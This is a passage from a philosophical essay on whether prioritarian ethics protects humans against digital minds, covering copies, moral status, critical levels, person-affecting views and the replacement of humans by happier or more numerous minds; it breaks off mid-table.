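Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. Suppose there are a hundred copies of the short-lived mind, each with a well-being of 1. If they are separate people, each contributes the square root of 1, for a total of 100. If they are all one person, that person has a well-being of 100 and contributes the square root of 100, which is 10. A total utilitarian would value the copies at 100 in both cases.

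Whether the human has priority also depends on whether the copies are separate people or one person. If 100 copies are separate people, each at a welfare level of 1, each has a stronger claim than a human at 100. If they are one person, that person is at 100, as well off as the human. With 10,000 copies, the one person would be at 10,000 and the human would have priority, even though each copy's experience would be the same as before.

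These figures assume that duplicate experiences add up. Bostrom and Shulman think they do, since two runs of a program should produce twice as much experience as one, other things being equal. If duplicates added nothing, the hundred copies would count as one person with a well-being of 1, who would have a very strong claim.

The case for treating copies as one person compares them to the stages of a human life. A woman of eighty may have less in common with herself at eight than two copies made this morning have with each other. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, as the earlier and later stages of a human life do. But the girl became the woman, whereas neither copy will become the other. This difference matters for priority. We can accept that a bad year counts for less in a long and happy life, because the same person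 also gets the good years. A copy deleted on its third day gets nothing from the other copies' pleasures, so it seems better to treat copies with different fates as separate people.

Parfit's theory of personal identity makes this harder to settle. Parfit held that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological connections and involves no further fact. If so, a life is less of a unit than we tend to assume, and we might apply distributive principles to parts of lives as well as to whole lives. McKerlie notes that Parfit also described an opposing effect. Someone who thinks the unity of a life matters little may care less about who receives a benefit and more about its size, which moves them towards utilitarianism. McKerlie doubts that this effect is large, because our belief that identity matters may never have depended on a further fact.

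A recent proposal would count redundant copies for less. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, suggests that an agent should value each being's well-being in proportion to how much of the agent's own identity that being carries, where identity is a pattern of information such as memories, values and relationships. The value of an outcome to the agent is

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …

where w is a being's well-being and c, its connectedness to the agent, runs from 0 to 1. If several beings carry the same piece of information, they split the credit for it equally. Suppose an AI has made a thousand identical copies of itself, each with a well-being of 1, and nobody else shares any of its pattern. Each copy then has a connectedness of 1/1,000, and S is 1. If the AI shuts down 999 of them, the last copy has a connectedness of 1, and S is still 1. Hendrycks compares this to shredding 999 of the last thousand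 copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact. Once the copies start to have different conversations and do different work, each carries something unique, and deleting one becomes a real loss.

On this method, the hundred short-lived copies would count for 1, rather than 100 or 10. This is plausible if what matters is preserving a pattern, but much less so if what matters is how the copies feel. The method implies that if one mind were in agony, creating another 999 identical minds in agony would not make anything worse.

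Hendrycks argues that the same rule stops humanity from replacing itself with trillions of generic AIs, because they would only split the credit for what they have in common. But most of the protection against replacement comes from evaluating the future from the standpoint of an existing community. In one example, the mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels enormous bliss, because the machine has no part in the city's shared life. This gives the mayor a reason to be loyal to Chicago, but it doesn't show that the world would be worse from an impartial standpoint with the machine in it, and it gives no extra weight to the worse-off.

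### Does it matter what a mind is made of?

Prioritarians have mostly worked out their view for human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2025 entry counts only human persons, though it concedes that excluding animals is a problem and leaves their inclusion to future research.

Under Shulman and Bostrom's Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. This rules out putting humans first by giving well-being less weight when it occurs in a computer. A companion principle covers beings that differ only in how they came into existence. A faithful simulation of a human brain with a well-being of 100 would therefore have the same claim to a benefit as a human at 100.

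Bostrom and Shulman allow for possible exceptions, since on some theories relationships can raise a being's status, as they may for pets and human babies. They also stress that equal status does not always call for equal treatment. A doctor may give a life-saving drug to the younger of two patients because that patient will gain more from it, and a government might limit the political power of illegally copied minds.

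The principle applies only to minds that match in function and experience, and a super-beneficiary has no human match. A prioritarian therefore still needs a way to compare very different kinds of mind. Philosophers have faced the same problem with animals and proposed three main answers.

### The same scale for every mind

The simplest answer is to apply g to the well-being of every being that has any. The philosopher Nils Holtug, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites on prioritarianism and animals, has a version of this approach that includes animals on the same terms as people. This approach fits the core of the theory, since prioritarians care about absolute levels of well-being and a mouse's level is low.

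In *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, Crummett (2021) sets out an argument by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If mice and people have equal moral status, then giving priority to the worse off, reducing inequality and ensuring that everyone has enough all favour mice, because people are so much better off. Kagan imagines a public policy of leaving out expensive cheeses for mice and seeds for birds. He finds this absurd and takes it as a reason to reject the approach. Crummett replies that this policy does not follow, because we can usually do much more for a human than for a mouse. The worst-off humans may also be worse off than any mouse, since a mind that can flourish more can probably suffer more too.

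This reply is weaker for simple digital minds, because an operator could help millions of them at once by keeping a server running. Suppose each has a lifetime well-being of 0.01. Under the square root, raising one of them to 0.02 counts as much as giving 0.83 points to a human at 100, which is 83 times the digital mind's gain. Under the logarithm, it counts as much as doubling the human's well-being. For a prioritarian who uses absolute levels, much therefore depends on whether the simplest programs have any well-being, and they may have none. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that extremely simple software could be conscious to some degree, but that these theories or readings may be wrong.

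A rule that protects humans from being outweighed by a crowd of simple minds can leave them unprotected against a single super-beneficiary. The rule is that a benefit that is tiny compared with what someone else stands to lose should not count against that loss, however many beings receive it. Many people think this about headaches, and would save one life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, considers whether the same rule could give humans precedence over insects, and rejects it by imagining a species whose capacity for well-being is vastly greater than ours. Lohmar notes that sentient AI could one day be such a species. Every human benefit is tiny next to the life of one such being, so the rule would have us save it rather than any number of humans. In Lohmar's example, we must choose between providing a benefit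 a million times larger than the largest human one and giving that largest human benefit to a billion people. Helping the people would do about a thousand times more good in total, but the rule forbids it.

### Well-being compared with capacity

A mouse with a good life for a mouse doesn't seem badly off, which suggests measuring each being against what it is capable of. In *Of Mice and Men* (2005), Peter Vallentyne gave the name "Problematic Conclusion" to the claim that equality would require large transfers from humans to animals. According to the summary in Practical Ethics' *If you’re an egalitarian, how come you’re a speciesist?*, his alternative is to distribute "fortune", which is well-being relative to a being's cognitive capacities. By that measure, a contented mouse would not count as worse off than a contented human.

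Super-beneficiaries could still count as worse off than humans by the standard of fortune, which compares a being's well-being with the most it could reach. Suppose a human has a well-being of 100 and could at best reach 125, while a super-beneficiary has 1,000 and could reach 10,000. The super-beneficiary has ten times the human's well-being, but it has achieved 10 per cent of its potential and the human has achieved 80 per cent. If a prioritarian sets priority by fortune but still counts benefits in points of well-being, the square root gives each point about 2.8 times as much weight when it goes to the super-beneficiary.

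She could instead measure benefits as fractions of capacity. A point of well-being is a much larger fraction of the human's capacity, so it would count about 28 times as much for the human. But this version values all full lives equally, however little well-being they contain. A program that reaches its maximum well-being of only 0.01 would matter as much as a human who reaches 125. If the program is cheap to run, it will have the better claim to scarce resources.

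Capacity is also an unstable standard for software. Lohmar suggests that we should ignore enhancements that no available technology could provide, so that a mouse is not unfortunate merely because an imaginary machine could give it centuries of bliss. For a digital mind, however, enhancement might be a routine upgrade. An owner could raise a mind's ceiling from 125 to 10,000 without changing anything in its life, and its fortune would drop from 80 per cent to 1 per cent. An owner could also weaken a mind's claims by building it with a low ceiling, but this does not seem like it should reduce what the owner owes it. Practical Ethics raises a similar objection about people, that on Vallentyne's account the interests of humans with severe cognitive disabilities would count for less than similar interests of people with greater capacities.

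Lohmar gives relative size a more limited role, using it only to help decide which benefits can count against a larger one. A benefit qualifies if it is big enough either in absolute terms or relative to what its recipient could achieve. Human lives can therefore weigh against the life of a super-beneficiary, and bees' lives against ours. But if the lives of many digital minds are at stake, they enter the comparison too.

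### Weights for moral status

Kagan's own solution is to give beings different moral statuses. He argues in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that the features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, and that we should expect beings with more of them to count for more. He applies this to distribution in the chapter *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, arguing that an animal has a weaker claim than a person at the same level of well-being and that its well-being adds less to the value of an outcome. He admits that the details are uncertain and that his modified priority view has problems.

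Weighting benefits by moral status can remove the priority that the simplest minds would otherwise have over humans. Under the square root, a small gain to a mind at 0.01 counts 100 times as much as the same gain to a human at 100. If the mind has a hundredth of a human's status, and status simply multiplies the weight of a benefit, the two gains count equally. But a scale that ranks mice and simple programs below humans also allows for beings above humans. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with higher moral status than a human a "super-patient", and such a being might also be a super-beneficiary. Under the square root, a human at 100 has 10 times the claim of a super-beneficiary at 10,000 if their status is equal, so the super-beneficiary would take priority if it had more than 10 times the human's status. The threshold would be 100 times under the logarithm and 10,000 times under γ = 2.

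Kagan accepts that there could be "superior beings", and finds the thought humbling but not unacceptable. Other philosophers hold that humans have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. This view would protect humans from super-patients, but its defenders must explain why status rises with mental capacity among animals and then stops rising at humans. To avoid ranking ordinary people by intelligence, Kagan considers whether status might rise in steps, staying constant over a range of capacities. Digital minds somewhat more capable than humans could then share our status. But Kagan finds several steps more plausible than a single one at the human level, so minds far more capable than ours might well have higher status.

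Crummett doubts that we need status to explain why the gap between mice and people does not trouble us. In fantasy stories, elves have much the same minds as humans but live for centuries. On the lifetime view, humans should have strong priority over them, yet few readers think elves should compensate humans for their shorter lives. An elf who reasoned as Kagan does about mice would conclude that humans have a lower status, which is clearly a mistake. Crummett thinks such gaps don't trouble us because we tend to discount inequalities that come from nature rather than from what people do. We would object if elves lived longer only because society gave them a medicine that it withheld from humans.

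Crummett takes no side on whether this tendency is justified. If it is, it does not favour humans over short-lived digital minds. A human's limited capacity for well-being is natural, much like the difference between humans and elves, whereas a digital mind that could have lived for centuries but lasted three days had a short life because its owner deleted it.

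## Does priority for the worse-off stop happier minds being created in place of humans?

When humans and digital minds share resources, priority helps a human because she already exists and is worse off than the digital minds. When the choice is which minds to create, neither the future humans nor the digital minds exist yet. A prioritarian then has to compare whole lives instead of benefits, which removes most of the protection that priority gives humans.

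### Replacing one human at a time

Hong's *Group prioritarianism* (2024) gives the clearest version of the argument for replacement. As in the earlier utilitarian example, he assumes that the resources for one human at 100 could support ten super-beneficiaries at 10,000 each. His principle of Beneficent Replacement is that any population containing a happy human would be better if it contained ten such super-beneficiaries instead of her and everyone else stayed the same.

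Anyone who accepts this principle can apply it repeatedly. If a future has 100 humans, one swap gives 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries, and a hundred swaps give 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If each swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then the world without humans is better than the original world and every mixture along the way. Defending a future with some humans in it therefore requires finding a swap that is not an improvement.

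Total prioritarians cannot accept the early swaps and reject the later ones. Their theory satisfies separability, the principle that we can ignore unaffected individuals when we compare two outcomes. A swap affects only the human and her ten replacements, so its value cannot depend on how many humans are left. The argument therefore depends only on how one human life compares with ten super-beneficiaries' lives.

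### What the square root changes

If we take the square root of each individual's welfare, the human contributes 10 and her ten replacements contribute 1,000 in total. Priority therefore reduces the utilitarian's thousandfold gain to a still enormous hundredfold one. This calculation assumes that prioritarians can compare populations with different members. Parfit denied that they can, and Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, thinks such comparisons require a revised form of the theory.

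The weighting function discounts how good each life is but not the number of lives. It also gives extra weight to well-being low on the scale, which a super-beneficiary's life includes too. The first 100 points of that life contribute 10, as much as the human's entire life, and the remaining 9,900 add 90.

Hong considers an extreme version of priority for the worse-off, in which well-being above the best human level adds no value. Even then, ten super-beneficiaries count as much as ten of the happiest humans, so replacing humans with them is still an improvement.

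Absolute priority for the worst-off is no better for humans. It kept humans nearly as well off as digital minds in the sharing case, but if we compare different populations by their worst-off members, a world with even one human at 100 is worse than one where everyone is at 10,000. Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two "Despotic" Conclusions in Population Ethics*, calls this kind of result the Despotism of the Worst-Off. Adding one person would be better than adding a large and mostly flourishing group, as long as that person was slightly better off than the group's worst-off member.

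Hong sets aside the possibility that digital minds have no well-being. Suppose that they would contribute nothing in that case, and that we rank outcomes by expected value. A total utilitarian would then favour the swap if the probability that they have well-being were above 0.1 per cent, and a prioritarian using the square root would favour it above 1 per cent. Even if well-being above the human level counted for nothing, the threshold would be only 10 per cent, since there are ten replacements. Someone averse to risking the whole future could reasonably demand a higher probability, because if digital minds lack well-being, every swap would be a mistake.

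### Critical levels

Some theories make it harder for a new life to count as an improvement. On a critical-level theory, adding a life makes the world better only if its well-being exceeds some level c. In the prioritarian version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a life at w contributes g(w) − g(c). Replacing a human at h with n digital minds at W is then an improvement when

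n[g(W) − g(c)] > g(h) − g(c)

If the human's life is above the critical level, the right-hand side is positive. But g(W) is greater than g(h) whenever the digital mind is happier, so the left-hand side is larger even if n is 1. With the square root and Hong's numbers, different critical levels give these results:

| Critical level | Contribution of one human at 100 | Contribution of ten minds at 10,000 | Ranking, best to worst |
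|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | Digital minds, human, nobody |
| 25 | 5 | 950 | Digital minds, human, nobody |
| 400 | −10 | 800 | Digital minds, nobody, human |
| 11,025 | −95 | −50 | Nobody, digital minds, human |
| 40,000 | −190 | −1,000 | Nobody, human, digital minds |

If the critical level is above the well-being of humans, human lives make the world worse even when nothing replaces them. In the example, adding the human is better than adding the super-beneficiaries only when the critical level is above 12,100, which is higher than the super-beneficiaries' own well-being. Every life in the example then makes the world worse, so the best outcome is an empty world. Hong notes that someone who set the critical level this high should favour extinction. No critical level makes the human's life worth adding while also ruling out her replacement by happier minds.

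The critical level cannot be zero if the weighting function is the logarithm. The logarithm falls without limit as well-being approaches zero, and Adler and Treich note that every Atkinson function with γ of 1 or more is undefined at zero. Simply adding up the logarithms of everyone's well-being implicitly sets the critical level at one unit, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. But the size of a unit is arbitrary. A human with a well-being of 100 contributes about 4.6 to the total. If we chose a larger unit, so that the same life measured 0.5, she would contribute about −0.7, and her existence would seem to make the world worse.

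Steeper functions have a worse problem, because when γ is above 1, the standard formula gives every life a negative value, however good it is. Nebel (2021) points out in *Utils and Shmutils* that, for any number of horrible lives, a large enough number of wonderful lives would then be worse.

Prioritarians who use these functions therefore need a positive critical level. For the logarithm, Subramanian's formula adds up ln(w/c), where c is the critical level. If c is 50, the human contributes 0.69 and the ten super-beneficiaries contribute 53, so replacing the human with them multiplies the total value by about 76. With γ = 2 and the same critical level, the replacement multiplies it by about 20.

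A positive critical level also undermines the argument for using Atkinson functions. Adler and Treich favoured these functions because multiplying everyone's well-being by the same constant never changes how the functions rank outcomes. With a critical level of 50, adding a life at 40 makes the world worse, but if we multiply everyone's well-being by ten, adding the same life at 400 makes it better. Nebel replies that making everyone ten times better off is different from measuring well-being in smaller units, since a change of units would also raise the critical level to 500. This seems right, and it means that a critical level is coherent, but also that Adler and Treich's argument no longer rules out other weighting functions.

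### Averages

Average prioritarians divide the sum of weighted well-being by the number of individuals. With the square root, the average in a world of 100 humans is 10. The first swap raises it to about 18, and further swaps keep raising it until it reaches 100, when no humans are left. The number of new minds doesn't affect the final average, so replacing all 100 humans with a single super-beneficiary would be just as good as replacing them with 1,000.

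Hong's claim that average theories imply Beneficent Replacement is not quite true, because the principle covers every population, including those whose other members are happier than the replacements. If one human with a welfare of 100 lives among 100 minds with a welfare of a million each, the average weighted value is about 990. Replacing her with ten minds at 10,000 each lowers it to about 918. But the average would be higher still, at 1,000, if neither she nor her replacements existed, so the exception does not help humans.

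### One giant mind

Total prioritarianism offers some resistance when the replacement is a single mind with enormous well-being. Suppose the resources that sustain 100 humans, each with a well-being of 100, could instead run one mind with a well-being of 100,000. The humans' total well-being is 10,000, so a total utilitarian prefers the single mind. Under the square root, the mind contributes 316 and the humans contribute 1,000, so a prioritarian prefers the humans. To outweigh them, the mind would need a well-being of more than a million, or 10,000 times that of one human. Under the logarithm with a critical level of 50, it would need about 6 × 10³¹.

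The giant scores lower than the humans because all of its well-being belongs to one individual. If the same hardware ran 100 minds at 1,000 each, total well-being would still be 100,000, but the square-root sum would be 3,162, which is higher than the humans' sum. Ten minds at 10,000 each would tie with the humans. Priority therefore protects humans from a giant only if nobody can divide the giant's hardware among smaller minds without losing much well-being.

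Critical-level utilitarians, who do not give priority to the worse-off, have no such protection. Subramanian shows that they must prefer adding one sufficiently well-off individual to adding ten billion people with good lives, which he calls the Despotism of the Best-Off. If each of the ten billion has a welfare of 100 and the critical level is 50, the individual needs a welfare of just over 500 billion, compared with a trillion if there were no critical level.

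Subramanian suggests a principle that would rule this out. If every life in two groups is above the critical level, it is better to add the larger group, however well off its members are. But ten super-beneficiaries outnumber one human, so the principle supports Beneficent Replacement.

### A limit on what one life can count for

Stroppa examines a general form of this problem, which he calls the Monstrous Conclusion. It says that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. Nozick's utility monster takes resources from people who already exist, but in Stroppa's case nobody loses anything, and there is no inequality because the monster is alone. If we still find the conclusion hard to accept, this cannot be because the monster harms people or is unfairly better off than others.

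Total, average and critical-level utilitarianism all imply the Monstrous Conclusion. So do prioritarian views that use the square root or logarithm of well-being, because both functions rise without limit, so a happy enough individual can outweigh any population. Parfit objected that we cannot imagine such a life. Stroppa answers that we cannot picture the vast populations in the Repugnant Conclusion either, but we can still understand the claim that no number of drab lives would be enough, and likewise the claim that no amount of well-being in one life would be enough.

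An upper limit on how well off any individual can be would also block the conclusion. Stroppa doesn't rely on one, because he thinks a theory of population ethics should cover every possible case. Whether such a limit exists matters more for actual digital minds, since hardware is finite and it may be impossible to build a mind that could outweigh billions of people.

Stroppa's solution is Asymptotic Prioritarianism. More well-being always makes a life count for more, but the moral value of one life approaches a limit that it never reaches. One function with this property is

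g(w) = w ÷ (w + 100)

A human at 100 contributes 0.5, a super-beneficiary at 10,000 contributes 0.990, and a giant at 100,000 contributes 0.999. Since no life contributes as much as 1, no single mind can outweigh two humans at 100.

This rules out the Monstrous Conclusion but not Beneficent Replacement. One mind at 10,000 contributes almost twice as much as a human, and the ten that replace her contribute about 9.9, nearly 20 times as much as she does. On this function, replacing eight billion humans would take just over four billion super-beneficiaries, and making them even happier would barely reduce that number.

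The limit of two humans comes from the 100 in the denominator. If that number were 1, a single mind could never outweigh more than 1.01 humans. But the limit can't be brought down to one human, because the function has to keep rising at welfare levels above the human one. Priority can therefore make the improvement from each replacement arbitrarily small, but it can't make replacing one human with one happier mind neutral or bad.

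Stroppa thinks the most promising versions of his theory include those that add a critical level, because they also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. However, a critical level makes it easier for a single very happy mind to outweigh humans. With a critical level of 50, the human's contribution falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, while the upper limit on a single mind's contribution falls only from 1 to about 0.67. One mind could then outweigh almost four humans instead of almost two.

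Stroppa accepts a drawback, the Absolute Priority Condition, which Atkinson functions with γ above 1 also imply. With this function, raising a human from 100 to 105 is better than any improvement to the life of a mind at 10,000, because that mind already contributes 0.990 of a possible 1.

He argues that anyone who rejects the Monstrous Conclusion must accept something similar. Suppose no single mind could outweigh a certain population, but some single mind could outweigh the same people if their lives were bad enough. Starting from those bad lives, the people are returned to their original level in small steps, one person at a time, and each step also makes the single mind enormously better off. The mind outweighs the people at the start but not at the end, so at some step a small gain to one person must have counted for at least as much as an arbitrarily large gain to the mind.

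The argument is convincing, but accepting the Absolute Priority Condition is a poor trade for a prioritarian whose main concern is replacement. The condition protects against replacement by one extraordinary mind, but replacement by a large population of digital minds is more likely.

### Can person-affecting views stop replacement?

Hong claims that every existing theory that ranks outcomes only by well-being favours giving everything to super-beneficiaries. This claim is too broad, because he doesn't survey theories on which inequality is bad in itself. Among the theories he covers, he thinks only strong person-affecting views can resist Beneficent Replacement. On these views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. On weak versions, being better for someone is one consideration among several, so a world of super-beneficiaries can still be better overall.

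The strong view blocks the swap if coming into existence is neither better nor worse for anyone than never existing. But it doesn't make the two populations equally good. To show this, Hong imagines a super-beneficiary called Super Siri who exists only after the swap. Making her well-being a hundred times higher would make the new population better, because it would be better for her. If the two populations had been equally good, this change would make the new one better than the old one, even though nobody from the old one would have gained anything. The populations must therefore be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. This removes the case for replacement but gives no reason to prefer humans.

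This protection may also fail if the digital minds' work makes everyone now alive slightly better off before the last humans die naturally. The replacement would then be better for some people and worse for nobody, so a strong person-affecting view could count it as an improvement. To avoid this, the view has to treat any two populations with different members as incomparable. But then a world with one extra child in which everyone else is much happier would not be better than our own. Hong mentions a related theory, from the philosopher Ralf Bader, which can compare populations only if they are the same size. It would not count replacing one human with ten minds as an improvement, but it could apparently count replacing one human with one happier mind as an improvement.

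Prioritarians have a particular reason to find person-affecting views attractive, because many of them think of morality as a way of settling people's competing claims. Adler (2009), in *Future Generations*, shows what goes wrong if they simply ignore anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes they are comparing:

| | Outcome x | Outcome y | Outcome z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 5 | 6 | 4 |
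| Jane | does not exist | 1 | 4 |

Outcome y is better than x, because only Henry counts and he gains a point. Outcome z is better than y, because it has a higher total and a more equal distribution. But x is better than z, because again only Henry counts and he is better off in x. The ranking is therefore circular.

Adler tentatively concludes that existence can be better for someone than non-existence. His test is whether a fully informed and rational person, thinking only of her own interests, would prefer living a given life to not existing. He therefore assigns people a well-being of zero in outcomes where they don't exist. This keeps the link between value and what is good for individuals, but it leads back to total prioritarianism. Ten super-beneficiaries would then benefit from existing far more than one human would.

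Another option is the Asymmetry, on which adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one does not make it better. This fits many people's views about having children, but it could favour digital minds. If one future human in a hundred would have a miserable life, the other 99 lives could not make up for it. A population of minds that engineers had reliably designed to be happy would contain no miserable lives, so replacing the humans with them would be an improvement.

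Even a view that gives weight only to existing individuals might support filling the world with copies of a super-beneficiary, if copying it counts as benefiting the original. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley considers cases in which one person splits into several. He argues that person-affecting views either face new versions of the problems they seemed to avoid or turn out not to be very person-affecting. Copying could make such splitting routine for software minds.

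The most serious problem for a strong person-affecting view is the one Shulman and Bostrom raised with their example of climate change. Hong gives a numerical version, adapted from a case of Parfit's. If we exploit the environment, present people have a welfare level of 110 and future people have 50. If we conserve it, present people have 100, and a different set of future people exists, also with 100. Most of us think conserving is better, but on a strong person-affecting view exploiting is not worse.

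If it is better to create people at a welfare level of 100 than different people at 50, it also seems better to create minds at 10,000 than humans at 100. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham proposes a person-affecting theory meant to handle Parfit's example by matching individuals in one outcome with counterparts in another. But if people at 50 can lose out relative to counterparts at 100, humans at 100 can presumably lose out relative to counterparts at 10,000.

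The alternative is to reject the judgement about conservation. The philosopher David Boonin does something close to this, arguing that we may create either a person with a very good life or a different person with a much worse life that is still worth living. Risberg shows in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* that Boonin's argument would also permit us to create someone whose life is not worth living instead of someone whose life is good. Both arguments are about what we may do rather than which outcome is better, but the strong person-affecting view has a similar implication. If we must ignore the well-being of anyone who exists in only one outcome, creating miserable digital minds instead of happy humans would not make the world worse.

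## Does priority for the worse-off favour large numbers of less happy minds?

Instead of digital minds much happier than humans, as in the last section, developers might build minds whose lives are far worse than ours but still worth living, especially if such minds are cheap enough to run in huge numbers. Filling the world with these barely happy minds is easier to justify under total prioritarianism than under total utilitarianism, despite the priority it gives to the badly off, because fewer of them are needed to outweigh a human.

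### How many minds outweigh one human?

Suppose each digital mind has a lifetime well-being of 1 and a human has 100. A total utilitarian prefers the digital minds once there are more than 100 of them. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each lifetime's well-being before adding them up counts each digital mind as 1 and the human as 10, so 11 digital minds are enough. On this view, replacing the human with those 11 is an improvement, even though total well-being falls from 100 to 11.

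Adler proves that this happens with every prioritarian weighting function on which a neutral life contributes nothing. Because the function flattens as well-being rises, a life with a hundredth of the human's well-being has more than a hundredth of the human's moral value, so fewer than 100 such lives are needed to match the human. The number depends on the function, and the table gives the number of digital minds that match one human with a well-being of 100 under total utilitarianism, the square root function and the bounded function w ÷ (w + 100) from the last section.

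| Well-being of each digital mind | Total utilitarianism | Square root | w ÷ (w + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | about 5,000 |

Under the square root, replacing a human with digital minds can count as an improvement however small the minds' combined well-being is. A hundred minds at 0.01 have the same weighted value as one human at 100, though their combined well-being is only 1. Under the bounded function, the minds always need a combined well-being of more than half the human's to match that value. This is because the bounded function gives a small gain at zero only four times the weight of the same gain at 100, whereas under the square root the weight grows without limit as well-being approaches zero.

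### The Repugnant Conclusion and a stronger version of it

These results are a form of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. To outweigh ten billion excellent lives at well-being level 100, a total utilitarian needs more than a trillion lives at level 1, but a prioritarian who values each life at the square root of its well-being needs only a little over 100 billion. Holtug (2007) calls the prioritarian version the "super-repugnant conclusion" in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, because the larger population can be better even if it contains less total well-being.

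Holtug explains this by dividing each life into units of well-being. The first unit has the most moral value, the second a little less, and so on. Creating someone produces units at the bottom of the scale, where they count most. It is therefore better to create a person who will have ten units than to give ten units to an existing person whose life is already worth living. In this sense prioritarians favour possible people over actual ones, although they care about the level at which the benefit falls, not whether the person already exists.

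Persson (2010), in *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare Diffusion*, calls the underlying problem the desirability of welfare diffusion. Prioritarians should want to spread a fixed quantity of well-being over as many recipients as possible, so that each gets a minimal benefit. Persson argues that egalitarianism does not imply this, because an equally happy population contains no inequality, whether everyone's well-being is at 100 or at 1.

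Holtug once thought this made total utilitarianism the more plausible theory for populations of different sizes, but he changed his mind, partly because prioritarians can say that a life at −100 is worse than a life at 100 is good. The square root does not cover negative levels, but an exponential function does. If the weight of a benefit halves with every 100 points, a life at 100 contributes 0.5 and a life at −100 contributes −1. About 145 minds at 1 are then needed to make up for one mind at −100, whereas a total utilitarian needs only 100. A prioritarian therefore has more reason than a total utilitarian to worry about creating many barely happy minds if some might turn out miserable.

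Holtug adds that in practice a vast increase in population would lower living standards, push many people's welfare below zero and lead to theft, rebellion and war. This is a good reason not to pursue the Repugnant Conclusion with humans. The reason is weaker for digital minds if engineers can reliably keep their welfare slightly above zero, but nobody knows whether they could.

The preference for numbers can also help humans, as it did against the single giant mind in the last section. It favours whichever kind of mind the same resources can support in greater numbers, so it works against humans when another kind needs fewer resources per mind.

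### What kind of mind would a prioritarian build?

A designer with fixed resources can choose between a few very happy minds and many less happy ones. Suppose that each mind costs F to keep at the neutral level and 1/k for every further point of well-being, so a mind at level w costs F + w/k. Let the weighting function be w^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The square root has a = 1/2, and a lower a gives more priority to the worse-off. The moral value that each unit of resources produces is then

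w^a ÷ (F + w/k)

A small increase in w raises the value of each mind but reduces the number of minds the designer can afford. At the best level, the two effects cancel in percentage terms, which happens when a/w = 1/(Fk + w). Rearranging gives

w* = aFk ÷ (1 − a)

With the square root, F = 1 and k = 100, the best level is 100. The next table shows what the designer could do with 10,000 units of resources.

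| Well-being of each mind | Number of minds | Total well-being | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,901 | 9,901 | 9,901 |
| 25 | 8,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 800,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 990,099 | 9,901 |

A total utilitarian would push well-being per mind as high as the technology allows, because upkeep uses resources without adding well-being, and running very few minds minimizes it. A prioritarian using the square root would stop at a well-being of 100 per mind and give up half of the well-being that the resources could have produced.

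If upkeep becomes cheaper, the minds in the prioritarian's best population are less happy. Halving F lowers the best level of well-being from 100 to 50 and doubles the number of minds from 5,000 to 10,000, while total well-being stays at 500,000. If F falls to 0.01, the best population is 500,000 minds at a level of 1. This happens because the designer always spends the same fraction of the budget, a, on raising minds above neutral, and when upkeep is cheaper, more minds share that money.

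In the original example, the best level is that of a good human life because of the values of F and k, and a different kind of mind might reach the same level with fewer resources. If each kind of mind is at its own best level, the moral value it produces per unit of resources is proportional to k^a ÷ F^(1−a). With the square-root function, this is the square root of k/F. A total utilitarian considers only k, the efficiency with which a mind turns further resources into well-being. The more weight a prioritarian gives to the worse-off, the more upkeep (F) matters and the less efficiency (k) matters.

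This can favour humans over giant minds. A mind that is 100 times as efficient as a human but needs 1,000 times the resources to stay at neutral produces only about a third as much value per unit of resources under the square-root function. But digital minds may need fewer resources than humans. If each needs 1/120 as much to stay at neutral, the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, and is otherwise no more efficient than a human, the resources for one human at 100 would support 120 digital minds at about 0.83 each. Total welfare would still be 100, but its moral value would be 11 times as great.

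Digital minds could be preferable even if they were much worse than humans at turning resources into well-being, and so were not super-beneficiaries. If they had a tenth of human efficiency and the same low upkeep, the best use of the human's resources would be to support 120 minds with a well-being of about 0.083 each. Total well-being would fall from 100 to 10, but the sum of square roots would rise from 10 to about 35.

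The bounded function gives a different answer in this last case. If each kind of mind is at its best level for that function, humans produce more than twice as much value per unit of resources as the inefficient digital minds. But if digital minds convert resources into wellbeing as efficiently as humans and need only 1/120 of the upkeep, they produce more than three times as much value as humans. So with a suitable weighting function, a prioritarian can favour humans over minds that need less upkeep but are less efficient, but not over minds that need less upkeep and are equally efficient.

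### Can prioritarians decline to compare populations?

These calculations assume that prioritarianism applies to outcomes in which different individuals exist. Parfit denied this in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), holding that his prioritarian principles cover only choices between outcomes containing the same people, and that for other choices "we need other principles". If he was right, prioritarianism implies neither the Repugnant Conclusion nor welfare diffusion. It also does not settle whether humans should be replaced, so it does not protect future humans.

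Prioritarians could borrow a principle from elsewhere. Holtug considers a theory that gives priority to the worse-off among people who exist in both outcomes and counts everyone else's well-being as a total utilitarian would. This avoids the super-repugnant conclusion, provided that the two populations have no members in common. Holtug rejects the theory because its rankings can be circular, as in this example:

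| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 64 | 64 |
| Ben | 16 | 49 | does not exist |
| Carla | does not exist | does not exist | 49 |

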